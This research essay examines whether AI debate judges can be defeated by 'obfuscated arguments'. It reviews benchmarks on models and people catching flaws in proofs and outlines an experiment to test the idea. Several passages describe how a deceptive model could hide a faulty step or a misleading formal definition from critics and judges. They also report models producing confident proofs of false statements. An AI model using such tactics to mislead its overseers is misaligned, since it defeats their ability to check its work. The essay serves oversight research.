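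Mahdavi and colleagues found that stricter checking led a language model to accept fewer flawed proofs but reject more correct ones. They tested gpt-oss-120B on 204 olympiad proofs, few of them correct. With one prompt, the model accepted 99% of the correct proofs, but only 46% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, 94% of the proofs it accepted were correct, but it rejected more than half of the correct proofs. On another set, the researchers had the model check each step separately and accept a proof only if every step passed. This raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 79% to 36%.

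Choosing the best of many attempts can make the problem worse. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, and the judge has a 15% chance of accepting each wrong proof, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is 15% with one attempt, 80% with ten and 98% with 24, so anyone who keeps generating proofs until one passes will almost certainly end up with a wrong proof.

Having the judge grade each proof several times removes random errors, but not mistakes it makes every time. If one wrong proof in 100 has a flaw the judge always misses, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 wrong proofs has such a flaw, and the judge will give that proof top marks every time. The more attempts there are, the more the choice of winner depends on the judge's consistent errors. Selection alone has this effect, as does training against a fixed judge.

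Choosing among several proofs can still help if some of them are correct. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs of each problem and choose one. Picking at random would have given a correct proof 26% of the time. Grading each proof separately raised this to 36%, and comparing proofs in pairs raised it to 47%. Mahdavi and colleagues generated 256 proofs of one olympiad problem at the limit of what gpt-oss-120B could solve. They narrowed these to 16 in a knockout tournament, then collected 32 verdicts on each finalist. This procedure chose a correct proof half the time, while a simpler tournament never did.

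All 48 candidate proofs for problems 5 and 6 were wrong, so the only mistake GPT-5 could make was to accept one. Many had also been selected by procedures like these, which may have made them more convincing than ordinary wrong proofs.

### Saying where the error is

In a debate, a critic has to identify the flaw for the judge as well as reject the proof. Pandit and colleagues measured both abilities on the 158 flawed solutions in *Hard2Verify*. In one prompt they asked for a label on every step, and in another they asked for the first wrong step.

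| Verifier | Flawed solutions rejected | First error identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80% | 49% |
| o3 | 76% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 1% |

The weakest models failed mainly because they marked almost every step correct. By contrast, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions when it labelled every step, but the published scores imply that it correctly located the first error in only 107. In more than a quarter of its rejections, it either marked a correct step as wrong or missed the first error and flagged a later step.

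An objection to a later step could still be useful, because a step that relies on a mistake is wrong too. But if the critic attacks a sound step, the prover can easily reply, and the judge may then accept the flawed proof. A score based only on whether the critic called the proof flawed would credit the critic in both cases.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well models detect and explain flaws outside olympiad mathematics. Their five datasets cover medicine, science, university mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Models had to say whether a solution was flawed and, if so, describe the error, which another model then compared with an expert's description. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at explaining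 what was wrong. In Lojban, no model did as well as the human expert on either task.

Recchia and colleagues also gave a model the correct solution and the flawed one, told it which was which, and asked for the first error. It named the same error as the experts in 74% of the science solutions and 93% of the mathematics ones. Models that had only the flawed solution missed some of these errors. Reference solutions barely helped in other tests, but this task was easier. The model had been told there was an error, and many of the flawed solutions were correct ones that someone had altered, so comparing the two could reveal the change. An official olympiad solution may use a completely different approach from the proof under review.

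Those inserted flaws are the main weakness of this evidence. GPT-4 drafted the errors in the mathematics and science sets, and people reviewed them, often rewriting the science ones to make them subtler. The medical errors arose naturally. Recchia and colleagues caution that deceptive models, or models trained in debate, may make different kinds of errors. Unlike the dishonest debater in 2020, someone who plants an error also knows where it is.

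One of their programming tests, which is closer to the problem with the circle proof, used explanations that gave the right verdict on a program for partly wrong reasons. Even experienced programmers described the same error as the reference annotator in only 26% of these explanations, compared with 60% of explanations that gave the wrong verdict. Some of the disagreement may come from explanations with several faults, but a correct conclusion seems to make people and models less likely to notice bad reasoning.

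### Proofs of false statements

Most of the flawed proofs in these collections support true theorems. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) instead asked models to prove false statements. They had GPT-5-mini alter problems from 2025 competitions to make them false but plausible, and a former IMO medallist then checked and refined the results, leaving 504 problems. In one case, the original task was to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number, and the altered task is to prove that it has no such root.

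GPT-5 was the least likely of ten models to accept the false statement, but it produced a supposed proof of it 29% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. On problems that originally asked for a proof rather than just an answer, GPT-5's rate was 39%. It was 48% when GPT-5 had failed to solve the original problem and 22% when it had succeeded.

Ignorance probably explains many of the failures on problems GPT-5 could not solve. The 22% is harder to explain that way, because GPT-5 had apparently proved the true version of each problem in a separate attempt. Some of those proofs may be wrong, though, since a small model graded them and it sometimes makes mistakes.

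These proofs meet one condition for obfuscation, since they argue for false conclusions. But nobody had to find the false step, because Petrov and colleagues' judge, also GPT-5-mini, could see the original problem and only had to say whether the response had accepted the altered one. *BrokenMath* therefore measures how often models write such arguments, but not how hard they would be for an opponent to refute.

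### Whether the flaws were hard to find

People found the errors in the graded proofs, so those proofs are not examples of flawed arguments that no one can refute. Grading took considerable effort, but not obviously more than writing a proof would. *Hard2Verify*'s annotators took 90 minutes on average to grade a solution, which is also the time per problem that IMO contestants get (four and a half hours for three problems). The annotators had official solutions and software to help them, but they also had to label every step.

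There is also evidence that the models could have found many of the errors they missed. Mahdavi and colleagues read several verdicts by the same model on the same proof. Often the model had identified the mistake in at least one verdict, but a majority vote discarded that verdict. Asking gpt-oss-120B to choose the best of its own verdicts raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 46% to 54%, though the model also rejected more correct proofs.

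More reasoning also helped models check proofs. Pandit and colleagues scored verifiers from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect steps. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high lifted gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 and the smaller gpt-oss-20B from 60 to 71. Combining up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Longer reasoning seems to help more than extra verdicts when a model has to follow one step after another.

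The mistakes Pandit and colleagues describe are also fairly plain. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation for a single value and then treated it as true for all values. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a case it needed to cover. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. On this evidence, most false acceptances were the judge's mistakes, and some were disagreements about how much detail a proof needs.

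These benchmarks measure how often models miss errors that people catch, but not how many errors both miss. If every grader misses a flaw, they label the proof "correct", and a model that accepts it scores a point. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements between their graders arose because one had overlooked an error, so at least some proofs are probably labeled "correct" because every grader missed a flaw.

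The scores are also out of date. GPT-5, the strongest judge in most of these comparisons, came out in 2025, and newer models may catch considerably more flaws. The 2026 tests on expert exam questions described earlier are a poor guide to how a current model would do on the 48 proofs. Recent models still accepted many wrong answers in those tests, but judging those answers depends more on specialist knowledge than checking an olympiad proof does.

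### Length and difficulty

If Barnes and Christiano are right, a small number of flaws should be harder to find in a longer argument. Testing this would require comparing proofs that differ in length but are equally difficult in other respects. None of the results above comes from such a comparison.

Models clearly do worse at finding errors when the problems are harder. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older benchmark with many easier problems, and 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*. But *Hard2Verify* also has stronger provers and more open-ended questions, so the drop can't be attributed to length.

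Simply comparing long solutions with short ones could be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps of the three provers in *Hard2Verify*, but it was also the weakest, and verifiers caught its errors most easily. Pooling all the solutions might therefore make long ones look easier to check only because a weaker model wrote them.

The solutions are also fairly short, averaging about nine steps. The steps can be dense, but a verifier can read every one instead of spot-checking.

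The studies mostly excluded the longest and most tangled proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues removed every proof longer than 10,000 tokens (several thousand words), noting that all of them were wrong. Pandit and colleagues dropped solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps, and graders for the Open Proof Corpus could decline a proof they found too convoluted. These were reasonable ways to get reliable labels affordably, but they also removed the proofs in which a flaw would have been hardest to find.

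## How well people and proof assistants catch flaws in proofs

Most of the proofs in these benchmarks solve competition problems, and graders often had an official solution to consult. Language models now also write proofs for research problems that nobody has solved before, so readers have no existing solution to compare them with. If experts checked such a proof carefully and still missed its flaw, that proof would be the closest thing in mathematics to a flawed argument that no one can refute.

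We can't list flaws that nobody has found, so we can only look at flaws that were found late and ask who had read the proof before then. A flaw may have survived because nobody looked, because experts looked only briefly, or because they searched hard and failed, and only the last of these would suggest obfuscation.

### How far human graders agree

Dekoninck and colleagues used the 90.4% agreement between graders in the Open Proof Corpus to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. If each grader errs with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, two graders agree with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*², so *p* is about 5%. Graders marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain, so some of their mistakes were on proofs they had not marked as uncertain.

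However, the graders' errors are not independent if every grader misses the same flaw. Both graders then accept the proof, and their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. If 5% of the proofs had such a flaw, the graders could still agree 90.4% of the time, but each would be wrong about 10% of the time.

The graders also worked quickly. Dekoninck and colleagues write that graders could not reasonably spend hours on each problem. About a tenth of the proofs were graded twice, and each person graded roughly 15 a day on average. When one grader overlooked an error, a second quick reading was often enough to find it.

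*Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an earlier study of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, reported that human experts found significant flaws in models' proofs and that models were poor graders. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the earlier study's older models, its small set of problems, and its harder task of giving each proof a score instead of a simple verdict.

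### Ten unpublished research questions

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set up a test called First Proof with ten questions from their own research. The questions had never been public (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). The organisers knew the answers but kept them encrypted until February 13.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and posted its attempts at midnight Pacific time, at the start of February 14. The Sociable reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of them, including the attempt at problem 2, had a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. But OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated February 20, lists only five such attempts and calls the one at problem 2 incorrect. The company attributes the change to the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community,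 but does not say which step was wrong.

The mistaken verdict therefore lasted at most six days. Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the submissions, and that they began questioning some plausible ones almost as soon as the answers were public. Readers seem to have missed the flaw on a brief reading. We don't know where it was, so we can't say how much work it took to find.

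OpenAI's procedure may also have made the attempts more convincing than a model's first try. For some problems, people chose the best of several attempts, and they sometimes asked the model to expand a proof after experts commented on it.

The organisers had also tested publicly available models, and *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) summarises the comments on those tests. It reports that one question was whether a probability distribution from quantum field theory and a shifted copy of it assign probability zero to the same events. They do not. The model's argument that they do assumed, without proof, that the original distribution assigns probability zero to the same events as a simpler, well-understood one. That assumption is false in three dimensions, but the rest of the argument followed correctly from it. The flaw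 was a single sentence, but it concerned the point the question was testing, so a specialist would know to look there.

A second round in June followed a procedure closer to a journal's. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents ten new problems from other mathematicians. Nature reported that anonymous specialists assessed answers from four AI systems. They could call an answer flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. According to Harvard FAS, they also recorded whether a middling grade was due to mathematical mistakes or inadequate citations. A proof marked for revision may therefore contain no mathematical error.

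### What Lean checks

A proof assistant checks each step of a proof mechanically, so a reader doesn't have to judge it. In Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel rejects the proof if even one step in 1,000 is wrong, however hard the mistake would be for a reader to spot.

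The kernel cannot tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A careless formal version might say that, for every number N, there are two primes above N that differ by at most 2. Lean would accept a proof of this, because nothing prevents the two primes from being the same number. Someone has to read the formal statement, and every definition it relies on, to notice the mistake. (A proof can also leave a gap or add an unproved axiom, but Lean can list these.)

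Such mistakes are common. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements in October 2026 and had merged 511 corrections of this kind.

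In seven other cases, the models found that a published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Expert readers presumably supply such assumptions without noticing. This makes mathematics easier to read, but it also means that a published theorem can be false as stated without anyone objecting.

Formal proofs are becoming easier to get. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared models on problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students. The best specialised formal-proof system solved less than 19% of the problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of those the researchers tested. By October 2026, Axiom Prover had produced formal proofs in Lean for 40 of the 50 journal theorems. That task may be easier in one respect, because people had already proved those theorems.

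### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down after a finite time. It published a long paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that the Lean code does not faithfully translate the paper. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the paper states a stronger estimate than the code proves. The formal check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

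Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If Hansen is right, the theorem holds even if the paper contains a mistake. But a reader who wants to understand why the theorem is true still has to check the paper's argument.

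OpenAI's figures also give a rough idea of how much work checking takes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model needed about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If formalising and verifying a proof takes about a fifth as long as finding it, a bad step should be too easy to find to count as obfuscated, provided that the formal proof follows the written one.

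A second announcement shows how a formal theorem can fall short of the claim people make about it. On October 26, OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists at first withheld the 1,147-page proof, saying they wanted to be convinced it was correct. After they released the Lean code, a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argued that it proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If so, the announcement could be misleading even if every step of the proof is valid. A later post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, reports that the committee has since released the manuscript too. According to the post, the committee's assessments of the main result mostly check that the Lean code matches the written claims.

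### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

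OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, Zvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions.

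Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. The error became known within a day of publication. It had probably gone unnoticed because few people, if any, had checked that calculation.

The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence about the other manuscripts, because experts can read only a few of them closely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his area. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct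 or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A flaw in such a paper could last for years because readers give up, but that wouldn't show that a determined reader couldn't find it.

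Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and it labeled at least one of the most prominent "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. The verdict she quotes doesn't identify a wrong step for a judge to check.

### Errors that survived repeated checks

Some flawed drafts have had much more scrutiny, though mostly from other models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several cases where OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, found errors that earlier reviews had missed.

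One draft claimed to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex (running on GPT-6 Astra) checked an early version in twelve independent rounds and found no error. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places and suggested how to fix them.

In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two algebraic constructions give the same result, and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed it three more times without finding anything wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof.

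The twelve failed checks are weaker evidence of obfuscation than they seem. OSVerify found the error in the Manin draft using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the GPT-6 Astra that had missed it, so a more capable critic was not necessary and a better procedure was probably enough. This points to critic failure, unless OSVerify used far more computation than it took to write the proof. The twelve checks were also less informative than checks by twelve different readers would be, because similar models tend to overlook the same things.

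The same notes report that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal reviewers had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision. These cases are good evidence that internal review misses real errors, but they cannot show how many errors OSVerify misses.

Critics raise false alarms too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined other people's assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced on August 1. They found that no confirmed substantive error remained in any of the main results. One reviewer had reported an error in the sixth result, then withdrew the report after looking at the typeset source. The supposed error was a missing bar over a symbol, which software had dropped when extracting text from the PDF.

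Sienicki and Sienicki did not reconstruct all ten proofs, and the evidence varies from proof to proof. Other researchers have independently reused the method behind one of them. Later work confirms another's conclusion that a conjecture is false, but nobody has independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples of a certain kind. Reusing a proof's method can expose a flaw that a reader would miss, because the method also has to give correct results in the new work.

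### Whether experts have searched hard and failed

None of these errors survived a long search by human experts who had good reason to think the proof was wrong. Readers had only days to check the First Proof submission, and the sign error lasted less than a day in public. Other models did most of the known checking of the drafts OSVerify corrected. Some remaining manuscripts may contain flaws that experts could not find in months of work, but so far few people have had the time or reason to look.

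Someone reading a proof of an open problem also usually doesn't know whether the conclusion is true, unlike the honest debater in 2020. OSVerify found mistakes in the eleven preprints, but their main conclusions were repairable, so an opponent who had known the right answers in advance would have had no reason to suspect those proofs. A stronger case for obfuscation would be a proof of a statement already disproved in Lean, in which specialists still could not find the bad step.

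There is also no sign that the models knew about their mistakes. OpenAI asked its models to solve the problems, and the errors look like failed attempts. A model that deliberately defended a false theorem could choose an argument because its weak point was hard to find, which an honest model has no reason to do. Requiring a Lean proof would stop it from hiding a bad step, but it could still try to put a misleading definition in the formal statement, so someone would have to check that every definition means what it appears to mean.

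## Experiments that would separate obfuscation from weak judging

An experimenter can tell the critic that a conclusion is false and measure how hard the critic searches for the flaw, neither of which happens when someone reads a newly published proof.

### Four tests

An experiment can check each part of the definition separately:

1. Knowledge: Does the opponent know that the conclusion is false?
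2. Location: With as much effort as the author spent, can the opponent name the faulty step more often than by guessing?
3. Judge: Does the judge decide correctly once someone points out that step?
4. Effort: Does more effort or a stronger opponent find the flaw, and how fast does the cost rise as the argument gets longer?

For an obfuscated argument, the first three answers are yes, no and yes, and finding the flaw takes much more effort than writing the argument did.

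The knowledge test matters because a critic that thinks the answer might be right may check a few steps and stop. The location test should be compared with random guessing, which finds the faulty step 11% of the time in a nine-step argument and 0.4% of the time in a 256-step one. The critic should also have to name a single step, since a critic that objects to every step will always include the faulty one.

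The effort test compares the work of checking an argument with the work of writing it. Longer arguments take more of both. If every step were as easy to check as to write, an opponent with the same resources as the author could check them all. A flaw stays hidden only if checking becomes harder than writing, which can happen when each step summarises a longer argument that nobody has written out. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a computation can be short in a form that an AI can judge but too long for the AI to write out in a form that people can judge.

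### How eight studies score

In this table, "passed" means the result is what an obfuscated argument would produce, and "failed" means it is not. Most of these studies were designed to answer other questions, so a failed test is not a criticism of the study.

| Study | Knowledge | Location | Judge | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano, physics debates | Passed | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
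| Michael and colleagues, debates between people | Passed | Failed | Failed | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues, detective stories | Passed | Failed | Failed | Not measured |
| *When does debate help a weak judge?* | Failed | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Failed | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Arcadia Alignment, selected arguments | Failed | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
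| Pandit and colleagues, olympiad proofs | Failed | Failed | Not measured | Failed |
| Recchia and colleagues, *FindTheFlaws* | Passed | Failed | Not measured | Failed |

No study passed any test except the knowledge test. The 2020 physics debates remain the best candidates for obfuscation, but largely because nobody ran the other tests on them. Barnes and Christiano wrote that there seemed to be no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every claim, and that at the early branches it was unclear which half of the argument was wrong. This was their impression, and they did not count how often a debater picked the right half.

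Some of the "not measured" entries are borderline. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports the judges' recall, the share of answers that received the correct verdict. Across three pairs of models, recall was 0.78 to 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.47 to 0.56 when the critic was wrong. Judges may usually decide correctly once they see the flaw, but these figures don't isolate those cases, because a critic also counts as right when it approves a correct solution or rejects a wrong one for a bad reason. The questions that critics got wrong were also probably harder, which would lower the judges' recall even if the judges ignored the critics.

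Arcadia Alignment came close to running the effort test in a debate, because its researchers could give the critic more attempts without giving the author more. But they measured whether the winning solution was correct, not whether the critic had found the flaw. Drawing ten critiques from a pool of 50 and keeping the most persuasive also makes the result depend on only a few critiques, since the top five account for 65% of the picks. The estimates became noisier as the researchers optimised the critic more.

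The two failures on effort come from studies that did not use debates. Pandit and colleagues' verifiers found more errors when they reasoned for longer, and in *FindTheFlaws* some models could explain errors that another model of the same period could not. None of the eight studies shows how the effort required changes with length.

### Why 100 debates are too few

If 3% of debates contain an obfuscated argument that always wins, a study of 100 debates will include three such debates on average but has a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of including none.

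Usually there will be a few obfuscated arguments, but they are hard to notice among the judge's other mistakes. If the judge gets 15% of the remaining debates wrong for ordinary reasons, the overall error rate is 17.6% instead of 15%. In 100 debates, chance alone typically moves the number of errors up or down by three or four, which is more than the obfuscated arguments add. Researchers would need about 1,600 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from error rates alone. They would also need to know that the judge's ordinary error rate was exactly 15%, and nobody knows that rate exactly.

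Finding the cause of every loss yields much more information from the same debates. Of about 18 losses, three would be due to obfuscation, and a careful investigator could examine all 18. An investigator who examined only nine would have a one in ten chance of missing all three.

If an investigator traces every loss in 300 debates and finds no obfuscation, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. That assumes the investigator recognises every case. Someone who recognises only half would need about 600 debates for the same limit. Michael and colleagues examined all the losses in their 154 debates between people. If none was due to obfuscation, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 2%, but only for questions about short stories.

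The transcript doesn't show whether the critic could have found the flaw. To test this, researchers could take each argument that beat the critic, give it to a fresh copy of the critic, say that the conclusion is false, and let the copy search with the same budget the author had. If the copy finds the faulty step, they could show it to the judge and ask for a new verdict.

Better judges would also help. If judges made ordinary mistakes in only 1% of verdicts, the error rate alone would be enough to detect obfuscated arguments in 3% of debates, given a sample of about 200 debates.

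### Designs that researchers have proposed

This is one reason to prefer Barnes's standard of very high reliability to a significant gain over a baseline. Researchers aiming for 99% accuracy could not overlook obfuscated arguments in 3% of their debates. Barnes also wanted well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply with each question. Such judges make each debate expensive, but the calculation above suggests that researchers would need far fewer debates.

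Michael described a related approach called sandwiching, in which non-experts use a method such as debate and researchers check whether they become as accurate as experts. This is also a demanding standard, but if a judge falls short of it, the cause could be obfuscation, a poor critic or the judge's own carelessness. The four tests would still be needed to find out which.

Irving wrote in 2025 that he and his colleagues hoped to build datasets for probing obfuscated arguments. Such a dataset would need conclusions known to be false. For the location test, it would also need flaws whose position the experimenters know but the debaters don't.

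Pfau suggested a different kind of dataset, made of questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. For example, the question might be whether a book uses Liouville's theorem, a result about functions of complex numbers, to prove that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root. The dishonest debater could present a correct proof that uses topology instead. Since that proof has no mistake to point out, the honest debater would have to persuade the judge that its own proof is more natural for a textbook.

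Pfau meant these questions as a stand-in for research advice, which often depends on taste. They would test how often an honest debater can find a stable argument. He was unsure what would count as independent evidence for such a question. The dataset would not suit the location test, because the false answer need not rest on a faulty step.

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for experiments with people wherever models are not yet capable enough to follow a method's rules. It lists several:

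- small trials to improve the design of later studies
- a test of whether cross-examination, the 2020 rule against ambiguous language, helps in new human debates
- prover-estimator debate with human participants
- experiments on whether small changes to what people are given produce very different outcomes

Cross-examination is relevant to obfuscation because, without it, a dishonest debater may be able to win with ambiguous wording and so have less reason to try anything harder. AISI notes that Michael and colleagues did not use cross-examination.

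By December 2026, researchers had carried out only parts of this programme. Guan and Hou had tried prover-estimator debate with small language models. Nobody appears to have published a trial of it with people, or a dataset of obfuscated arguments or of Pfau's textbook questions. Michael and colleagues had used experienced debaters and let the judge decide when to stop, which comes close to the deep engagement Barnes wanted, but their study predates her request and used short stories. *When does debate help a weak judge?* listed deliberately making debate fail among its next steps. A reader also persuaded the team to plan tests with critics and judges from different model families, which might reveal errors that related models all miss.

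### An experiment in outline

The following design would run all four tests on the same 600 arguments, 200 at each of three lengths (16, 64 and 256 steps). At each length, 100 arguments reach a false conclusion through exactly one faulty step. The other 100 are honest controls, with a true conclusion and no faulty steps. In both groups, the conclusion depends on every step.

The experimenters need to be certain about the answers, so they check the steps with Lean or by running code, and separately prove that the false conclusions are false. The same model then rewrites all 600 arguments so that a change of style can't reveal the altered step.

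Copies of one model play both sides. The copy defending the argument doesn't know where the flaw is, as in the 2020 definition. The experimenters tell the critic whether the conclusion is true, but its job is always to attack. It is an honest critic looking for a real error when the argument is flawed, and a dishonest one claiming that there must be an error somewhere when the argument is a control. The judge isn't told which kind of debate it is reading, and the controls would show whether it can tell the difference.

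The experimenters record how much text the model generated to produce each argument, including private reasoning, and give the critic the same amount to search for the flaw. If each step took 500 tokens, the critic would have 8,000 tokens for a short argument, 32,000 for a medium one and 128,000 for a long one. They repeat the search with four and sixteen times as many tokens, then have a different model of similar ability do the search.

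In the location test, the critic names one step as flawed. It also says which half of the argument contains the flaw, then which half of that half, and so on. This can reveal partial knowledge that a single guess would miss. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 flawed arguments at each length.

| Steps | Expected from guessing | Needed to beat chance | If the critic picks the right half 75% of the time |
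|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.3 | 11 | 32 |
| 64 | 1.6 | 5 | 18 |
| 256 | 0.4 | 3 | 10 |

"Needed to beat chance" is the smallest score that guessing would reach less than 5% of the time. The last column shows why statistical significance isn't enough. A critic that is right 75% of the time at every split does far better than chance on the long arguments but still fails to find the flaw in 90 of them.

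The judge test comes after the debates. A fresh copy of the judge reads each flawed argument with the faulty step marked and a one-sentence explanation of the error. It also reads the honest arguments, each with a plausible but mistaken objection to a sound step. Without the honest arguments, a judge that rejects anything with an objection attached would get a perfect score. It would be reasonable to require at least 95 correct verdicts out of 100 on each kind of argument. If the judge falls well short of that, the experimenters should replace it before attributing its mistakes in the debates to obfuscation.

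For the effort test, the experimenters find how much effort the critic needs to locate half the flaws and divide it by the author's effort. If this ratio is 1 at all three lengths, the critic can keep up. If it is 4 at every length, a developer could compensate by giving the critic four times as much computing power. If it rises from 1 to 4 to 16 as the argument gets 16 times as long, the critic needs 256 times as much effort, and no fixed multiple of the author's effort will be enough.

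To test whether stable arguments solve the problem, the design also needs a separate set of questions on which the honest side writes its own argument, using independent evidence where it can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover to find only one stable way of breaking down the problem, even if others are unstable. A majority vote over independent pieces of evidence can provide a stable breakdown. If three independent observations are each 90% likely to be right, at least two will be right 97% of the time. The experimenters can then alter a few of the supporting claims slightly and see whether the judge's verdict changes, much as AISI proposes.

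### What each result would mean

Barnes and Christiano's suspicion would gain support if the critic did no better than chance on the longer arguments, the judge ruled correctly once it saw the faulty step, and the effort ratio rose with length. The judge should also have difficulty telling the honest controls from the flawed arguments. If it could tell them apart without anyone locating a flaw, obfuscation would be much less useful to a liar.

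If weak judges and critics are the main problem, a critic given the same budget as the argument's author should find most flaws, or a different model should find the ones it misses. The remaining wrong verdicts should come mostly from judges who still accept an argument after seeing its faulty step. Better training for judges and critics would then be a sensible response.

A third possibility is that the critic does no better than chance on the flawed arguments, but the honest side usually wins with a stable argument of its own. That would support the hope behind prover-estimator debate. The experimenters would need to include both empirical and mathematical questions to test whether the benefit is larger for the empirical ones.

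Comparing argument lengths would test Irving's claim that past experiments were too weak. If critics find nearly all the flaws in 16-step arguments and hardly any in 256-step ones, the short debates of earlier studies could not have revealed the problem. If critics do equally well at every length, his claim loses some support but is not ruled out, because a model can still read 256 steps in full, and an argument about a large research project could be much longer.

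### Planted flaws and flaws that models find themselves

The main objection to this design is that the experimenters choose the flaws. A planted error may be easier to find than one a model would settle on after many attempts to get a false conclusion accepted. It could also be harder to find, if the experimenters know the subject well and the model doesn't. Either way, the results might not carry over to models that learn to deceive in training.

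Experimenters could also build a second set of arguments by giving a model conclusions already known to be false, having it write many arguments for each, and keeping those that the judge finds most convincing. Code is one possible source of such conclusions, since a program that fails hidden tests is known to be wrong even when nobody can say why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate obfuscation with a program that fails in a way that neither its author nor its reviewer can readily identify.

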